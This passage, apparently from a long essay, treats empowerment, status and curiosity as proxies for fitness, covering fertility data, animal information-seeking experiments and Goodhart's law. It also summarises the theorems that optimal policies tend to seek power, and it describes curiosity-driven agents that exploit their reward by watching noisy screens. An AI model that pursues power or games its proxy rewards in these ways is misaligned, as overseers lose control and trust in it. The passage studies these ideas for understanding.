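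In his account of status, much of a person's ability to control the future depends on other people, so anyone who wants control will come to want influence over them. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) makes this idea precise. It defines an agent's *plasticity* as the amount of information that flows from its observations to its actions, or roughly how much what it sees changes what it does. If Alice and Bob are alone in a world, Alice's actions are Bob's observations, and her empowerment equals his plasticity. In poker, a larger pile of chips lets Alice make more kinds of bet, which gives her more ways to affect how Bob plays. Similarly, a manager controls her staff to the extent that they respond to what she does.

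Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how the brain's motivations might inform AI safety, objects that status and fun are separate inborn drives. In terms of the four layers, he puts the pleasure of status in the reward function. Cannell answers that status is a learned value that needs no drive of its own, because a learner who wants control will discover that other people are a means to it. A small child, for instance, gets most of its food and comfort by affecting what its parents do.

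Cases where status brings no control could help separate the two views. People hate being laughed at by strangers they will never meet again, which seems easier to explain if the desire for esteem is inborn. Cannell could reply that a habit learned among family and friends carries over to strangers, so the example isn't decisive.

They could also both be partly right. Selection may have built a direct pleasure in deference because deference gave our ancestors more control. Empowerment would then explain why the drive evolved, but people would want deference itself. This would fit the weak hypothesis, but it would weaken Cannell's claim that our values are simple, because each inborn drive could stop leading to control independently of the others. Video games may be an example. They give players an exaggerated sense of control, which is why Cannell calls them "empowerment superstimuli", but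 they hardly change players' control over the rest of the world.

Curiosity is harder to derive from empowerment than status is. Cannell reasons that an agent has to understand the world before it can control it, so intelligent agents "first seek to be surprised, then to control, and finally to exploit". But an agent that knows little can't calculate what it would gain by learning more. Salge and colleagues say that empowerment isn't designed to make agents explore. If an agent already has high empowerment in a place it barely knows, that measure gives it no reason to look around.

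Abel and colleagues prove that control and responsiveness can also compete. For a given agent and environment, empowerment plus plasticity over the same stretch of time can't exceed a limit set by the numbers of possible actions and observations. Their example is a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the room at one end, the lever has no effect and a coin toss decides whether the light is on, so the mouse always learns something new from the light but can't control it. At the other end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse learns nothing new from it. In the rooms between, the light depends partly on the lever and partly on chance.

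A mouse that wanted only control would go straight to the last room. The theorem doesn't rule out Cannell's sequence, since an agent can have high plasticity first and high empowerment later, much as a person can spend childhood learning and adulthood using what they learned. The theorem also concerns the influence an agent actually has, not the most it could have, so it doesn't imply that an agent with many options must learn badly.

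Data from games suggest that curiosity and empowerment differ in practice. Across Matusch and colleagues' agents, the two curiosity-related measures correlated at 0.95 with each other, but at 0.66 and 0.55 with empowerment. Singh and colleagues' box-opening agents show how selection could reward exploration directly, which seems a more likely origin for curiosity than a calculation about future control.

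### Planning for the distant future

Cannell's most general argument uses *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same means, such as resources and survival. Cannell argues that the more an agent cares about the distant future, the more its best plan will look like a plan for empowerment, almost regardless of what it values. This argument doesn't depend on how any particular drive arose.

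In reinforcement learning, a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 reduces the value of later rewards, so that a reward *t* years away counts for γ*ᵗ* of its full value. Suppose a farmer can harvest one crop a year starting now, or spend ten years clearing land and then harvest two a year forever. The first plan is worth 1/(1 − γ) and the second is worth 2γ¹⁰/(1 − γ), so clearing the land is better if γ¹⁰ is greater than ½, or γ is above about 0.933. The calculation is the same whether the farmer wants grain, grapes or tulips. As γ approaches 1, ten years without a harvest matter less, and farmers with different tastes all start by clearing land. Likewise, Cannell expects that for agents in general, planning for almost any value converges in the limit with planning for empowerment.

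Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a related result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They define the power of a situation as how well an agent could do from there, on average, across many possible reward functions. Power differs from empowerment, though both tend to be high when an agent has many options. Suppose an agent must go left, where there is one place to settle, or right, where it can choose between two. The three places are worth different amounts, and the agent cares mainly about where it settles. The best place is on the right in four of the six ways to assign the three values to the places, so going right is optimal for most of the possible goals. The theorems extend this counting argument to larger decision problems with certain symmetries.

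These theorems concern what is optimal for most reward functions when every way of shuffling the rewards counts equally. They don't show that seeking power is optimal for every goal, that a process such as evolution or machine learning will produce an agent that behaves optimally, or that the goals such a process produces are typical of the shuffled set. The last limitation matters most for the study of proxies, because fitness is one particular objective. If the only good nesting site is on the left, going left is better for fitness however many options there are on the right.

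Animals also can't be arbitrarily patient. An animal with a 10% chance of dying each year must value a benefit ten years away at no more than 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the same benefit now. At that rate the farmer should plant immediately. Fertility ends too, often well before death, so an animal that keeps building options can miss the chance to use them. The limit argument works best for an agent that expects to last far longer than any animal does.

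Empowerment can also become useless as a guide when an agent looks too far ahead. Salge and colleagues consider an agent in the 100-cell maze that looks 100 steps ahead. It can reach every cell from every other, so its empowerment is the same everywhere and gives it no reason to prefer one cell to another. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after gods too powerful to find any structure in the world. In a larger world the problem would appear only at longer horizons, and death would still mean lower empowerment than any cell in the maze.

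### Goals that use up options

The limit argument works best early in a plan. The farmers agree about clearing the land but disagree when they have to decide what to plant. Cannell's own sequence ends with agents that "exploit" their control, and they need a goal other than empowerment to decide when to do so and for what. Money, for example, leaves the most options open while it stays in the bank. The banker would give up some of those options if she had a child or paid for her nephew's education, though either could raise her inclusive fitness.

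Empowerment and fitness diverge most clearly when an animal sacrifices itself for relatives. Suppose an animal can expect one more offspring, but could give up its life to save three full siblings who can each expect one more. In Hamilton's rule, *rb* is ½ × 3 = 1.5 and *c* is 1, so selection favours the sacrifice even though it reduces the animal's empowerment to zero.

Cannell accepts that altruism is an exception, but suggests that families and allies form a loose larger agent, whose empowerment altruism serves. This would explain why the survival of three siblings might be worth the loss of one animal, but not how much each relative should count. Inclusive fitness weights relatives' offspring by relatedness, whereas the channel capacity of a group contains no such weights. Selection would have to add them through something else, such as a stronger attachment to closer kin.

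A theory of behaviour can include specific wants alongside a general one. Kiefer compares empowerment with *active inference*, a theory in which an agent chooses plans partly for the information they will bring and partly for how well they match outcomes it prefers, such as a normal body temperature. He cites an earlier claim that empowerment is the special case of active inference in which every plan is equally good at producing the preferred outcomes. That condition closely resembles the proviso about having no specific goals. When an animal is fed, safe and not in its breeding season, its preferences may favour no particular plan, and it can then reasonably be guided by keeping its options open. On the grid, an agent would breed only if it also had a preference for the nest that outweighed the options it would lose there.

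## When status and wealth stop producing descendants

A person's options are hard to count, so it is hard to check whether empowerment leaves people with more descendants. Wealth and rank are easier to measure. An anthropologist can count a man's cattle and his children, and some governments hold tax and birth records for everyone in the country. Researchers can use this information to estimate how closely status was linked to reproduction in the past and how much of that link remains.

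### Nonindustrial societies

The broadest evidence comes from *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016). It combines 288 statistical results from 46 studies, limited to societies where contraception and modern medicine had little influence. Some studies measured men's status by wealth or political influence, and others by strength or hunting skill, which tend to bring status.

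The overall correlation between status and reproductive success was 0.19, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If the standard deviation in men's number of children were three, men one standard deviation above average in status would have about 0.6 more children than average. The correlation depended on the outcome and on the marriage system. In this table, a positive number means higher status went with greater success.

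| Outcome | Some men have several wives | Monogamy |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving children | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Children born | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mating success (wives, affairs, early marriage) | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Lower child mortality | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Wife's youth, health or productivity | 0.00 | 0.15 |

Of these measures, the number of surviving children is the closest to fitness. High-status men had more surviving children mainly because they had more mates and more births, and better child survival contributed little. Von Rueden and Jaeggi infer that men's status-seeking evolved more to win mates than to care for children, although they note that parents cannot prevent many childhood deaths.

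*The Tsimane Health and Life History Project*, an overview of long-running research with the Tsimane of Amazonian Bolivia, describes several routes by which status leads to more children. Men who can win fights have more children within marriage than other men their age. So do men respected for their skill or character, and the respected men's children are also less likely to die. Both kinds of men have more affairs, but the strongest route seems to be that respected men marry women who start having children earlier.

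Von Rueden and Jaeggi found no significant difference between foragers and other societies in how strongly men's status correlates with reproduction, even though many foragers share food widely and resist anyone who tries to dominate them, which might have made status matter less. The correlation was 0.18 for foragers, 0.17 for people who garden with simple tools, 0.18 for farmers and 0.29 for herders, though the estimate for herders rests on only 15 results. If today's foragers resemble those of the past, the drive for status was tied to men's fitness long before people kept herds or had kings.

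The link was always weak, however. A correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the differences between men. For male rank and mating success in other primates, the same method gave 0.80 on a transformed scale. This corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.66, still several times the human figure for mating success. Even a weak link can be enough for selection to produce a drive.

These findings all concern men. Women in these societies often have important roles in making decisions and settling disputes, but von Rueden and Jaeggi say that what shapes women's status is still an open field of research. It is therefore less certain that ambition like the banker's benefited ancestral women than that it benefited ancestral men.

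### The challenge from modern societies

Sociobiologists, who study social behaviour as a product of natural selection, assumed that people use favourable circumstances to leave more descendants. Vining (1986) argued in *Social versus reproductive success* that modern urban societies contradict this assumption, and he called the conflict the central theoretical problem of the field. He reviewed evidence that people with more wealth, success and measured ability had fewer children. The exceptions were people who had their children between 1935 and 1960, when birth rates were rising. Sociobiologists had most often cited those generations to support their theory.

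The conflict is less of a problem for Tooby and Cosmides' view that people carry out inherited programmes whether or not these still lead to children. But this explanation is too easy unless researchers can find when status stopped leading to births.

Pérusse (1993), in *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*, studied a representative sample of men from an industrial society and found that their status was unrelated to how many children they had. He then used how often they had sex to estimate how many children they would have had without contraception. Status accounted for as much as 62% of the variation in this potential fertility. Pérusse concluded that status still led to more mating, but that contraception and monogamy kept this from leading to more births.

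The 62% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.79, far above the 0.13 to 0.20 for mating success in nonindustrial societies. But it is the highest of his estimates and depends on inferring conceptions from how often people had sex, so the true relationship may be much weaker. Monogamy can't be the whole explanation, since status and surviving children still correlated at 0.19 in monogamous nonindustrial societies.

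Nettle and Pollet (2008) disputed the finding that status and births are unrelated. Their main data came from British men born in a single week of March 1958. According to Collins's blog post about their work, *Male income and reproductive success*, the data covered the men up to age 46, by which time men have had about 96% of their children. Men with higher incomes had more children, mainly because poorer men were more likely to have none. Women with higher personal incomes had fewer children.

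Nettle and Pollet also found that selection on men's wealth was weakest in industrial countries and strongest in subsistence societies where many men have several wives. Even the smallest estimates were at least as large as those biologists report from field studies of other species. So industrial life seems to have weakened the link between wealth and men's fertility but not eliminated it.

### Income, education and childlessness

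Income at a single age can be a poor guide to a person's wealth. A trainee surgeon may earn little at 28 and a great deal at 50, and many women earn less just after a birth. *The relationship between life-course accumulated income and childbearing* (Kolk, 2022) reduced this problem by adding up people's incomes from age 20 to as late as 60. The data covered Swedes born between 1940 and 1970, except those who had migrated or died before the end of the study.

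In every cohort, richer men had more children. Men with the lowest incomes averaged fewer than 1.5 children, and men in the higher brackets averaged well over 2. The very highest earners averaged about 3.5 children if born in 1940 and about 2.5 in later cohorts, though few men earned that much.

Women with very low disposable incomes had the most children among women born in 1940 but the fewest among those born in 1960. In the later cohort, fertility was highest at incomes somewhat above the median. It dipped at very high incomes but stayed above the population average.

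Part of this reversal may come from Kolk's use of disposable income, which includes parental leave benefits and the child allowances that the state usually pays to mothers. When Kolk counted only earnings from work, the pattern for later cohorts of women was mixed. Mothers of two earned the most, childless women earned relatively little, and mothers of five earned the least. Women born in 1970 who had two children by age 42 had earned more than childless women, despite spending over two years away from work on average. For men, both measures gave much the same result.

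Large families contribute little to the Swedish pattern, because fewer than 7% of people have four or more children. Most of the pattern comes from the difference between people with two or three children and people with one or none. As in Britain, low income is linked to childlessness more strongly than high income is to large families. Poor men may have trouble finding partners, but other factors, such as ill health, could also reduce both a man's income and his chance of becoming a father.

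Having children also affects income. In American data, *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part II* found that women with higher typical incomes had fewer children. The negative association with giving birth was strongest for income in the year just before the birth. Income two or three years earlier showed no negative association and sometimes a positive one. This suggests that women's incomes fell because they were having children. Higher net worth, which is less sensitive to a year of lost pay, was associated with having more children, at least among white women.

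Education and income often have opposite associations with the number of children people have. *Income and Sex Moderate the Association Between Population Density and Reproduction*, which analysed data from 23 nations, shows how the association with education can hide the one with income. Without controls for age, sex and education, income hardly predicted the number of children (coefficient 0.002). With those controls, the coefficient for income rose to 0.034, while the coefficient for education was −0.037. Educated people tend to earn more, so a comparison by income alone is partly a comparison by schooling. One possible reading is that the long education people undertake to gain status reduces the number of children they have, while the income it helps bring increases it.

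The association with education is also changing. Kolk, citing other research, reports that in recent Scandinavian cohorts, more educated men have more children, while education is only weakly related to how many children women have. In Japan, according to *Salaries, degrees, and babies*, men with university degrees were more likely than other men to have children in every cohort but the oldest. Among women born between 1956 and 1970, those with degrees were less likely to have children than those without, but the difference was not significant for women born between 1971 and 1975.

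Vining's claim about measured ability has a counterexample too. *Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men* used tests that men took for military service and compared brothers, which removes many differences in family background. Relative to men with an IQ of 100, those in the lowest category had 0.58 fewer children and those in the highest had 0.14 more. This result may not hold everywhere, because *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability* cites a review that found a negative association between ability and fertility in modern Western societies.

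Vining's claim, then, no longer holds for modern societies in general. It is wrong about men's income in Britain and Sweden, and about the disposable income of Swedish women born around 1960 or later. It still fits many findings about education and women's earnings. *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* also supports it, finding that in a group of Chilean women past childbearing age, those of higher social position had fewer children.

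These comparisons are between people in the same society, as the definition of fitness requires. By this standard, a rich Swedish man with 2.5 children has higher fitness than a poor one with 1.4. But the rich man could afford to raise many more, and his rivals' small families don't explain why he doesn't.

### Fewer children now, more descendants later?

A wealthy man might stop having children because a few well-funded children will eventually leave more descendants than a large family. The more children parents have, the less they can give each one. If inherited wealth helps later generations reproduce, a small family could catch up with a large one in number of descendants.

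*When fecundity does not equal fitness* found evidence of such a trade-off among Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The study used church registers to count women's children and grandchildren, and looked at whether women who had more children had fewer who survived and reproduced. Families then had neither modern healthcare nor reliable birth control.

*Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) tested the idea in a modern society, starting with 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929. The researchers used official registers to follow these people and their descendants until 2009, when all of the grandchildren and many of the great-grandchildren had been born. For each generation, they recorded school marks, university entry and family income, as well as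 survival to age 16, marriage before 40 and number of children.

Because later generations were still having children, Goodman and colleagues also estimated each cohort member's long-term fitness:

estimated fitness = the sum over living descendants of relatedness × expected number of further children.

The expected number of further children depended on the descendant's age, sex and existing children. A granddaughter who could expect another 1.2 children would add ¼ × 1.2 = 0.3 to the total. A grandson who would have no more children would add nothing himself, but his existing children would count separately.

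Small families did help socially. Cohort members from families of one or two children had school marks 0.33 standard deviations higher than those from families of seven or more, and family incomes 0.21 standard deviations higher. The advantage was greatest in families that were already well off. It reached the cohort's grandchildren but faded. The size of the original family explained 2.0% of the variation in education among cohort members and 0.3% among their grandchildren.

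These advantages did not lead to more descendants. Cohort members had 1.7 children on average, and those who had more children also had more grandchildren, more great-grandchildren and higher estimated fitness. The relationship was nearly linear, with no sign that the benefit levelled off or reversed in very large families. Number of children correlated at 0.84 with estimated fitness.

High social position had a different effect from small family size. People born into unskilled manual families had an estimated fitness about 0.10 standard deviations lower than those born into the highest occupational class. Much of the difference came from childlessness among men from poorer families. Cohort members born into privileged families therefore had a small reproductive advantage, but their children did not have more children than other cohort members' children did. Their grandchildren had fewer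 children by 2009, mostly because these families had children later.

This is strong evidence against the idea that small families lead to more descendants within a few generations in a country like Sweden. It is weaker evidence about rare disasters, because twentieth-century Sweden avoided famine and invasion, when inherited wealth might decide who survives. Goodman and colleagues also counted only direct descendants, so their measure would miss any help that childless people gave to their nieces and nephews. Still, anyone who defends small families as a route to fitness has to explain how they would eventually produce more descendants.

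### Why the tie loosened

One of several evolutionary explanations in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* is that modern contraception separates sex from reproduction, and selection has not had time to respond. People have a strong desire for sex, and until recently they did not need an equally strong desire for large families. Pérusse's results fit this account, since status in his sample still predicted how often men had sex.

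Contraception makes small families easier to choose, but it doesn't explain why people want them. Easy access also came too late to account for many of the small families in the Uppsala cohort. According to Kolk, Swedes have had largely unrestricted access to abortion and most contraceptives since the mid-1960s, when the youngest members of the cohort were already in their mid-thirties. Many couples must have limited births in other ways, such as older contraceptive methods.

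Another explanation is that competition for status has made each child more expensive. Goodman and colleagues describe a version by the anthropologist Kaplan, in which people evolved to balance having more children against gaining wealth and status for themselves and their existing children. This worked when wealth and status strongly affected whether children survived and reproduced. In a modern economy, almost all children survive, but parents can keep spending on education and other advantages almost without limit. The old balance then leads them to have fewer children than would maximise their fitness.

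Some evidence suggests that wealthy parents do feel this pressure. In *Optimizing Modern Family Size*, Lawson and Mace (2010) found that poorer and less educated mothers perceived the greatest economic cost in going from one child to two, but richer and better-educated mothers perceived the greatest cost for every child after that. The Uppsala results are consistent with this, since small families brought the largest educational benefits to the children of well-off parents.

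Economists also point to the cost of parents' time. High earners lose more income for each hour away from work, so children cost them more unless they can pay someone else to look after the children. On this account, richer people will have fewer children unless their extra income outweighs the cost. Swedish men don't fit this prediction, perhaps because mothers there still take most of the parental leave, or because the state pays for much of the cost of raising children.

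Kolk cites research in Quebec and Israel that linked increases in child benefits to higher fertility. *Is a Positive Relationship Between Fertility and Economic Development Emerging* compared regions within European countries and found a positive or only slightly negative relationship between income and fertility in France, Belgium, Sweden and Norway. These countries were early to help parents combine work and family. The timing fits an explanation based on cost, but the regional comparison did not test whether the policies caused the pattern.

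A third possibility is that people copy those who succeed. Imitating a respected hunter probably helped even someone who couldn't tell which of his habits made him successful. In a society where doctors and executives have small families, the same tendency might lead people to copy the family size along with the career. This account fits the historical record, in which high-status groups were the first to have fewer children. It also fits the fact that people in industrial societies spend more time with non-relatives, who may have less interest in encouraging them to have children.

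But low fertility could also spread from high-status groups to others because each group faced the same costs at a different time. Sweden provides a weak test of whether imitation explains the spread. If people mainly copy the successful, fertility should rise once high earners have more children. Kolk found that average completed family size stayed stable across cohorts while the relationship between women's income and family size reversed. Imitation may take longer, or people may copy education and careers more than income.

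Better tests would change one factor at a time. For example, a region might get cheap contraception but no new schools, jobs or media. If contraception is the main cause, births should fall, mostly through fewer unintended pregnancies, while people have as much sex as before. If births do not change, couples probably wanted the families they had.

A government could test the cost explanation by reducing school fees or childcare prices in some places but not others. If the explanation is right, fertility should rise most among parents who were spending heavily to keep their children competitive. Researchers could test the imitation explanation in communities that start to see prosperous people with small families, such as on television, before their own costs change. If people are imitating what they see, births should fall first among viewers and the people who know them.

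More than one explanation could be right. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* separates the origins of low fertility from its spread and its persistence. Rising costs could have led wealthy families to have fewer children, imitation could have spread the habit to people whose costs had changed less, and contraception could have made low fertility easy to maintain.

### How much of the gap is a failed drive?

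There is little sign that the desire for status is itself failing, either because seeking rank no longer brings it or because rank no longer attracts partners. Men with higher incomes are still more likely to become fathers, and the higher-status men in Pérusse's sample still had more sex. Most of these data measure the status people reached, not how much they wanted it, so they don't capture what people lost by seeking status and failing.

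Men have fewer children than they could afford, and nearly all of that gap seems to come from a drive that still works, but in a changed environment. Status still brings men some reproductive advantage, but sex no longer leads automatically to births, and competition gives parents reasons to stop having children early. It is less certain how much of the gap this explains for women, because there is little evidence about how status benefited ancestral women and because having children often reduces women's earnings.

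The evidence suggests that the weakest part of the human set of drives, judged by fitness, is the desire for children, not the desire for rank, though it doesn't support an exact percentage. When sex regularly led to births, the desire for children didn't need to be strong enough to produce a large family by itself. The banker is also a less typical example than she first appears. Among Swedish women born in 1960, those with very high disposable incomes had more children than average.

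## Curiosity and appetite, and the ways a drive can fail its objective

Birth records can show that a drive no longer produces descendants, but the reason is hard to identify because contraception, schooling and the cost of children all changed within a few generations. In a laboratory, a researcher can remove the benefit of a drive and keep everything else the same. This is easy with curiosity, because the researcher can offer an animal information it cannot use.

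### Paying for useless information

Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, adapted a test that the psychologist Thomas Zentall and his collaborators had developed with pigeons. The bird chooses between two options, waits ten seconds, and gets either food or nothing. One option gives food 20% of the time, and a signal immediately shows whether food is coming. The other gives food 50% of the time, but its signals don't show whether food is coming. The bird can't act on the information, so it should choose the 50% option. Zentall's pigeons preferred the 20% option. A bird that always chooses it gives up 60% of the food it could have had.

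The six starlings that Vasconcelos and colleagues tested were even more consistent, choosing the 20% option 99.9% of the time by the end of training. Their preference stayed the same when the researchers cut that option's chance of food to 15% and then to 10%, at which point the birds were missing out on 80% of the available food. At 5%, they still chose it about 75% of the time on average, though the birds varied so much that this could have been chance. They clearly preferred the other option only when this one never gave food.

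The starlings knew what the signals meant. When the researchers let them choose between signals directly, they chose the one for certain food over an uninformative one more than 80% of the time, and the one for no food about 5% of the time.

One explanation is that the birds want uncertainty to end. Another is that they like good news more than they dislike bad news. Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2024) review such experiments in *To know or not to know?* and find evidence for both. Pigeons don't seem interested in signals that clearly indicate only bad outcomes, which favours the second explanation. But rats prefer the informative option even when no distinct signal announces food, so the good-news signal can't be the whole reason for their choice.

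A signal that a win is coming can also keep an animal gambling. In *Gambling-like behavior in pigeons*, Smith, Beckmann and Zentall (2017) gave pigeons a choice between a large, uncertain reward and a smaller, certain one. Without informative signals, the birds lost interest in the large reward as it became less likely. When a "jackpot" signal came before each win, they kept choosing the large reward.

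Not every species will give up so many rewards for advance information. *Rats' performance in a suboptimal choice procedure implemented in a natural-foraging analogue* reports that in most studies, rats choosing between a 20% and a 50% chance of reward take the 50% option. Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Do goldfish like to be informed?*, gave eight goldfish two options that were each rewarded half the time, so choosing advance information didn't reduce their rewards. The fish learned what the signals meant but showed no preference over more than 500 choices each. Being able to associate signals with rewards therefore doesn't seem to be enough to produce a preference for information. Some birds and mammals may have evolved a further mechanism for seeking it, though eight fish of one species are a small sample.

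Monkeys strongly prefer to learn the size of a drink in advance when they don't have to give up any water to find out. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, trained two macaques to choose between coloured targets by looking at them. A big or small drink of water followed a few seconds later, and the two sizes were equally likely whichever target the monkey chose. One target produced a symbol that revealed the size of the drink, and the other produced a random symbol. One monkey chose the informative target about 80% of the time, and the other chose it nearly always.

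To test whether the monkeys were using the information to prepare their mouths for the water, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka ran a version in which a second symbol always revealed the size of the drink well before it arrived. The monkeys still wanted to know earlier. The researchers also recorded 47 neurons that probably release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from rewards. The same neurons that responded to the prospect of more water responded to the prospect of information. In terms of the four layers, this is some evidence that information acts as a reward in itself, although the experiment couldn't show how the monkeys came to value it.

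### Risking a shock to learn a magic trick

People will risk discomfort to satisfy their curiosity. In *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*, Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020) showed videos of magic tricks and pictures of food to 32 volunteers who had not eaten for at least two hours. After each item, the volunteers rated how much they wanted to know the secret or eat the food, then saw a wheel of fortune showing their chance of losing a gamble, which ranged from one in six to five in six. They could refuse the gamble. If they accepted, winning meant they might learn the secret or get the food after the experiment, and losing meant they could expect more electric shock at the end.

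The volunteers accepted fewer gambles as the risk of a shock rose. At any given risk, they accepted more when they were more curious, and curiosity affected their choices about as much as hunger did. A second experiment with 29 people tested whether curiosity made the odds look better than they were. There was no sign that it did, so people seem to have understood the risks they accepted. Curiosity also predicted acceptance in brain-scanning experiments with another 61 people, some of whom saw trivia questions instead of magic tricks, though desire for food had a stronger effect.

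Lau and colleagues never delivered any shocks, but most participants believed they were coming, and 89% of those asked rated their expectation at three or more out of five. The researchers had set the strength at a level each person found uncomfortable but not painful, so the experiments show that people will risk discomfort for trivia, but not whether they would risk serious harm. In *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, the shocks were real, and most participants left alone with the device still tried all four of its settings. Many said afterwards that they had been curious.

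### How the preference could pay in the wild

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that the starlings' preference is useful in nature, where a hunter can act on what it learns. Suppose a bird spends *s* seconds finding prey and *t* seconds chasing it, catches it with probability *p*, and needs *h* seconds to eat it. Its food per second is

*p* ÷ (*s* + *t* + *ph*).

If the bird can tell immediately that a chase is hopeless, it can give up and spend chasing time only on the prey it will catch. Its food per second is then

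*p* ÷ (*s* + *pt* + *ph*).

Suppose a full chase lasts ten seconds. If a bird catches one kind of prey 20% of the time but can tell at once when the prey will escape, it spends ten seconds chasing per catch. If it catches another kind 50% of the time but learns of an escape only at the end, it spends twenty. The first kind yields more food per second of pursuit, however rarely the bird catches it. A starling that judged its options by this rate in the laboratory would behave as these starlings did. The theory also predicts that information should lose its appeal if it arrives just before the outcome, too late to save any time, and Vasconcelos and colleagues found this in a second experiment.

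But the calculation leaves out search time. With search time included, the informative prey gives more food only if the bird finds new prey within about 3.3 seconds. If finding prey takes 30 seconds, the other prey gives twice as much. The preference could therefore reduce how much food a bird gets, even in the wild, if the bird often had to choose between two prey animals at once.

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that foraging decisions evolved for meeting opportunities one at a time. A hunter that meets an animal has to decide whether to chase it or keep looking, and it loses little time on prey that shows early that it will escape. In support of this, each starling's response times to the options presented alone predicted its choice when it saw both. This makes it plausible that the preference is beneficial on average, but the experiments did not measure how much wild starlings gain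 from it.

A similar shortcut may explain why people like novelty. In *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans*, Wittmann, Daw and colleagues (2008) found that people were more likely to choose unfamiliar pictures even when familiarity had nothing to do with the outcome. They suggest that the brain uses novelty as a rough proxy for how uncertain an option is. Trying uncertain options is often worthwhile because some turn out to be valuable, but uncertainty is itself only a rough guide to what is worth learning.

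### The noisy television

Programmers can build a simple form of curiosity into an agent by giving it a larger reward the worse it predicts what it will see next. As the agent gets to know a room, its errors shrink and it has a reason to move on. But if the room contains a television showing random images, its predictions there will never improve. The agent can then get the most reward by watching the screen, even though it learns nothing from it.

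Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested this "noisy TV" problem in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. They first trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 games and other simulated worlds, and many made good progress in games without receiving the score. They then put a television in a maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel. With the television, agents took far longer to learn to reach the goal, though some eventually reached it reliably.

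*Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, from the same year, changed what the agent had to predict. A second neural network, with fixed random settings, turned each image into a set of numbers, and the agent was rewarded for failing to predict them. These numbers depend only on the current image, so the agent can learn them for familiar images even if it can't predict what comes next. The agent beat the average human score in *Montezuma's Revenge*, the game whose rewards are too rare to find by random exploration. But after collecting the rewards it could get, it would often jump back and forth over a moving skull, because dangerous moments were rare in its experience and so remained rewarding.

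Later methods try to separate what an agent hasn't learned from what it can't learn. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, trained several predictors and rewarded the agent for visiting places where their predictions disagreed. With enough experience of a screen showing random images, the predictors all settle on the same average image. Their predictions are still wrong, but they match, so the reward disappears. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, rewarded improvement in prediction instead. They argue that with methods based on uncertainty, the agent eventually leaves the screen, but wastes a lot of experience first.

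These methods make noise less attractive to an agent, but they don't separate useful facts from useless ones. An agent rewarded for learning could spend a long time getting steadily better at memorising the cracks in a wall while the exit was in the next room. Curiosity only helps with a task if some of what the agent can learn is also useful for that task.

Animals may have some protection against noise. In *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques* (Iki, Iwaoki and colleagues, 2026), Japanese macaques played a touchscreen game with no food or other reward. Each of two buttons made a puppet pop up from behind a hedge. With one button, the puppet's position varied moderately around a place that shifted from time to time, and with the other it was completely random. The monkeys chose the moderately variable button 59.9% of the time, compared with 46.4% when the buttons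 produced only sounds. In a separate experiment, they also shifted towards moderate variation and away from a puppet that barely moved. The shift away from the random button is the opposite of what an agent stuck at a noisy television would do, but the evidence is modest because only five monkeys played the random version long enough to be included.

### Beetles, bottles and giant eggs

Appetites for food and mates also rely on cues, and an artificial object can provide the cue without the benefit. *Beetles on the Bottle* (Gwynne and Rentz, 1983) describes male jewel beetles in Western Australia repeatedly trying to mate with brown beer bottles. The glass was shiny and had rows of small bumps, like a much larger version of a female's wing covers.

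A *supernormal stimulus* is an exaggerated cue that attracts an animal more than the natural one does. Tinbergen found that an oystercatcher would try to sit on a giant artificial egg rather than its own. An *evolutionary trap* occurs when conditions have changed and following a once-reliable cue leads an animal to a choice that harms its survival or reproduction. A supernormal stimulus need not be a trap, since a bird that briefly prefers a false egg may lose very little.

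Examples like these can't show how common traps are, because biologists are more likely to write about a beetle that tried to mate with a bottle than about the many beetles that found females. To estimate the rate fairly, researchers would need to choose a sample of environmental changes without knowing how animals had responded, then count how often a change led animals to make worse choices.

### Four routes to mismatch

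A drive can fail because the environment changes the results of familiar behaviour. The starlings are a clear case if Vasconcelos and colleagues are right about foraging in the wild. Seeking early information saves a bird time where it can abandon a chase, but loses it food in a box where it has to wait anyway. The explanation that attributes small families to the cost of children is similar, because investing heavily in each child adds fewer descendants than it used to, now that almost all children survive.

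A drive can also fail because a new option satisfies it without the usual result. Male beetles can still reproduce by courting females, but some now spend their time courting bottles. Contraception similarly lets people satisfy the desire for sex without reproducing, though they choose it knowing what it does. The noisy television satisfies curiosity by providing surprise without learning.

Even familiar options can cause a mismatch between a drive and its objective when a learner pursues the drive to an extreme. A starving animal that eats more will probably leave more descendants, but if it keeps eating the same food beyond what its body can use, it can become too fat to move or breed well.

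An extreme can disappoint for a second, purely statistical reason, which is one form of *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a measure to lose its link with what it measures once someone optimises it. Suppose an animal or an engineer chooses among many options by a score:

proxy = value + error.

Suppose value and error are independent and each has a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About one option in 430 scores 4 or more. Value and error have the same distribution and contribute to the score in the same way, so on average each accounts for half of it. An option that scores exactly 4 therefore has an expected value of 2.

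This option is still very good, since only about 2% of options have a true value above 2. An option's expected value is only half its score, but it still rises with the score. For example, an option that scores 10 has an expected value of 5.

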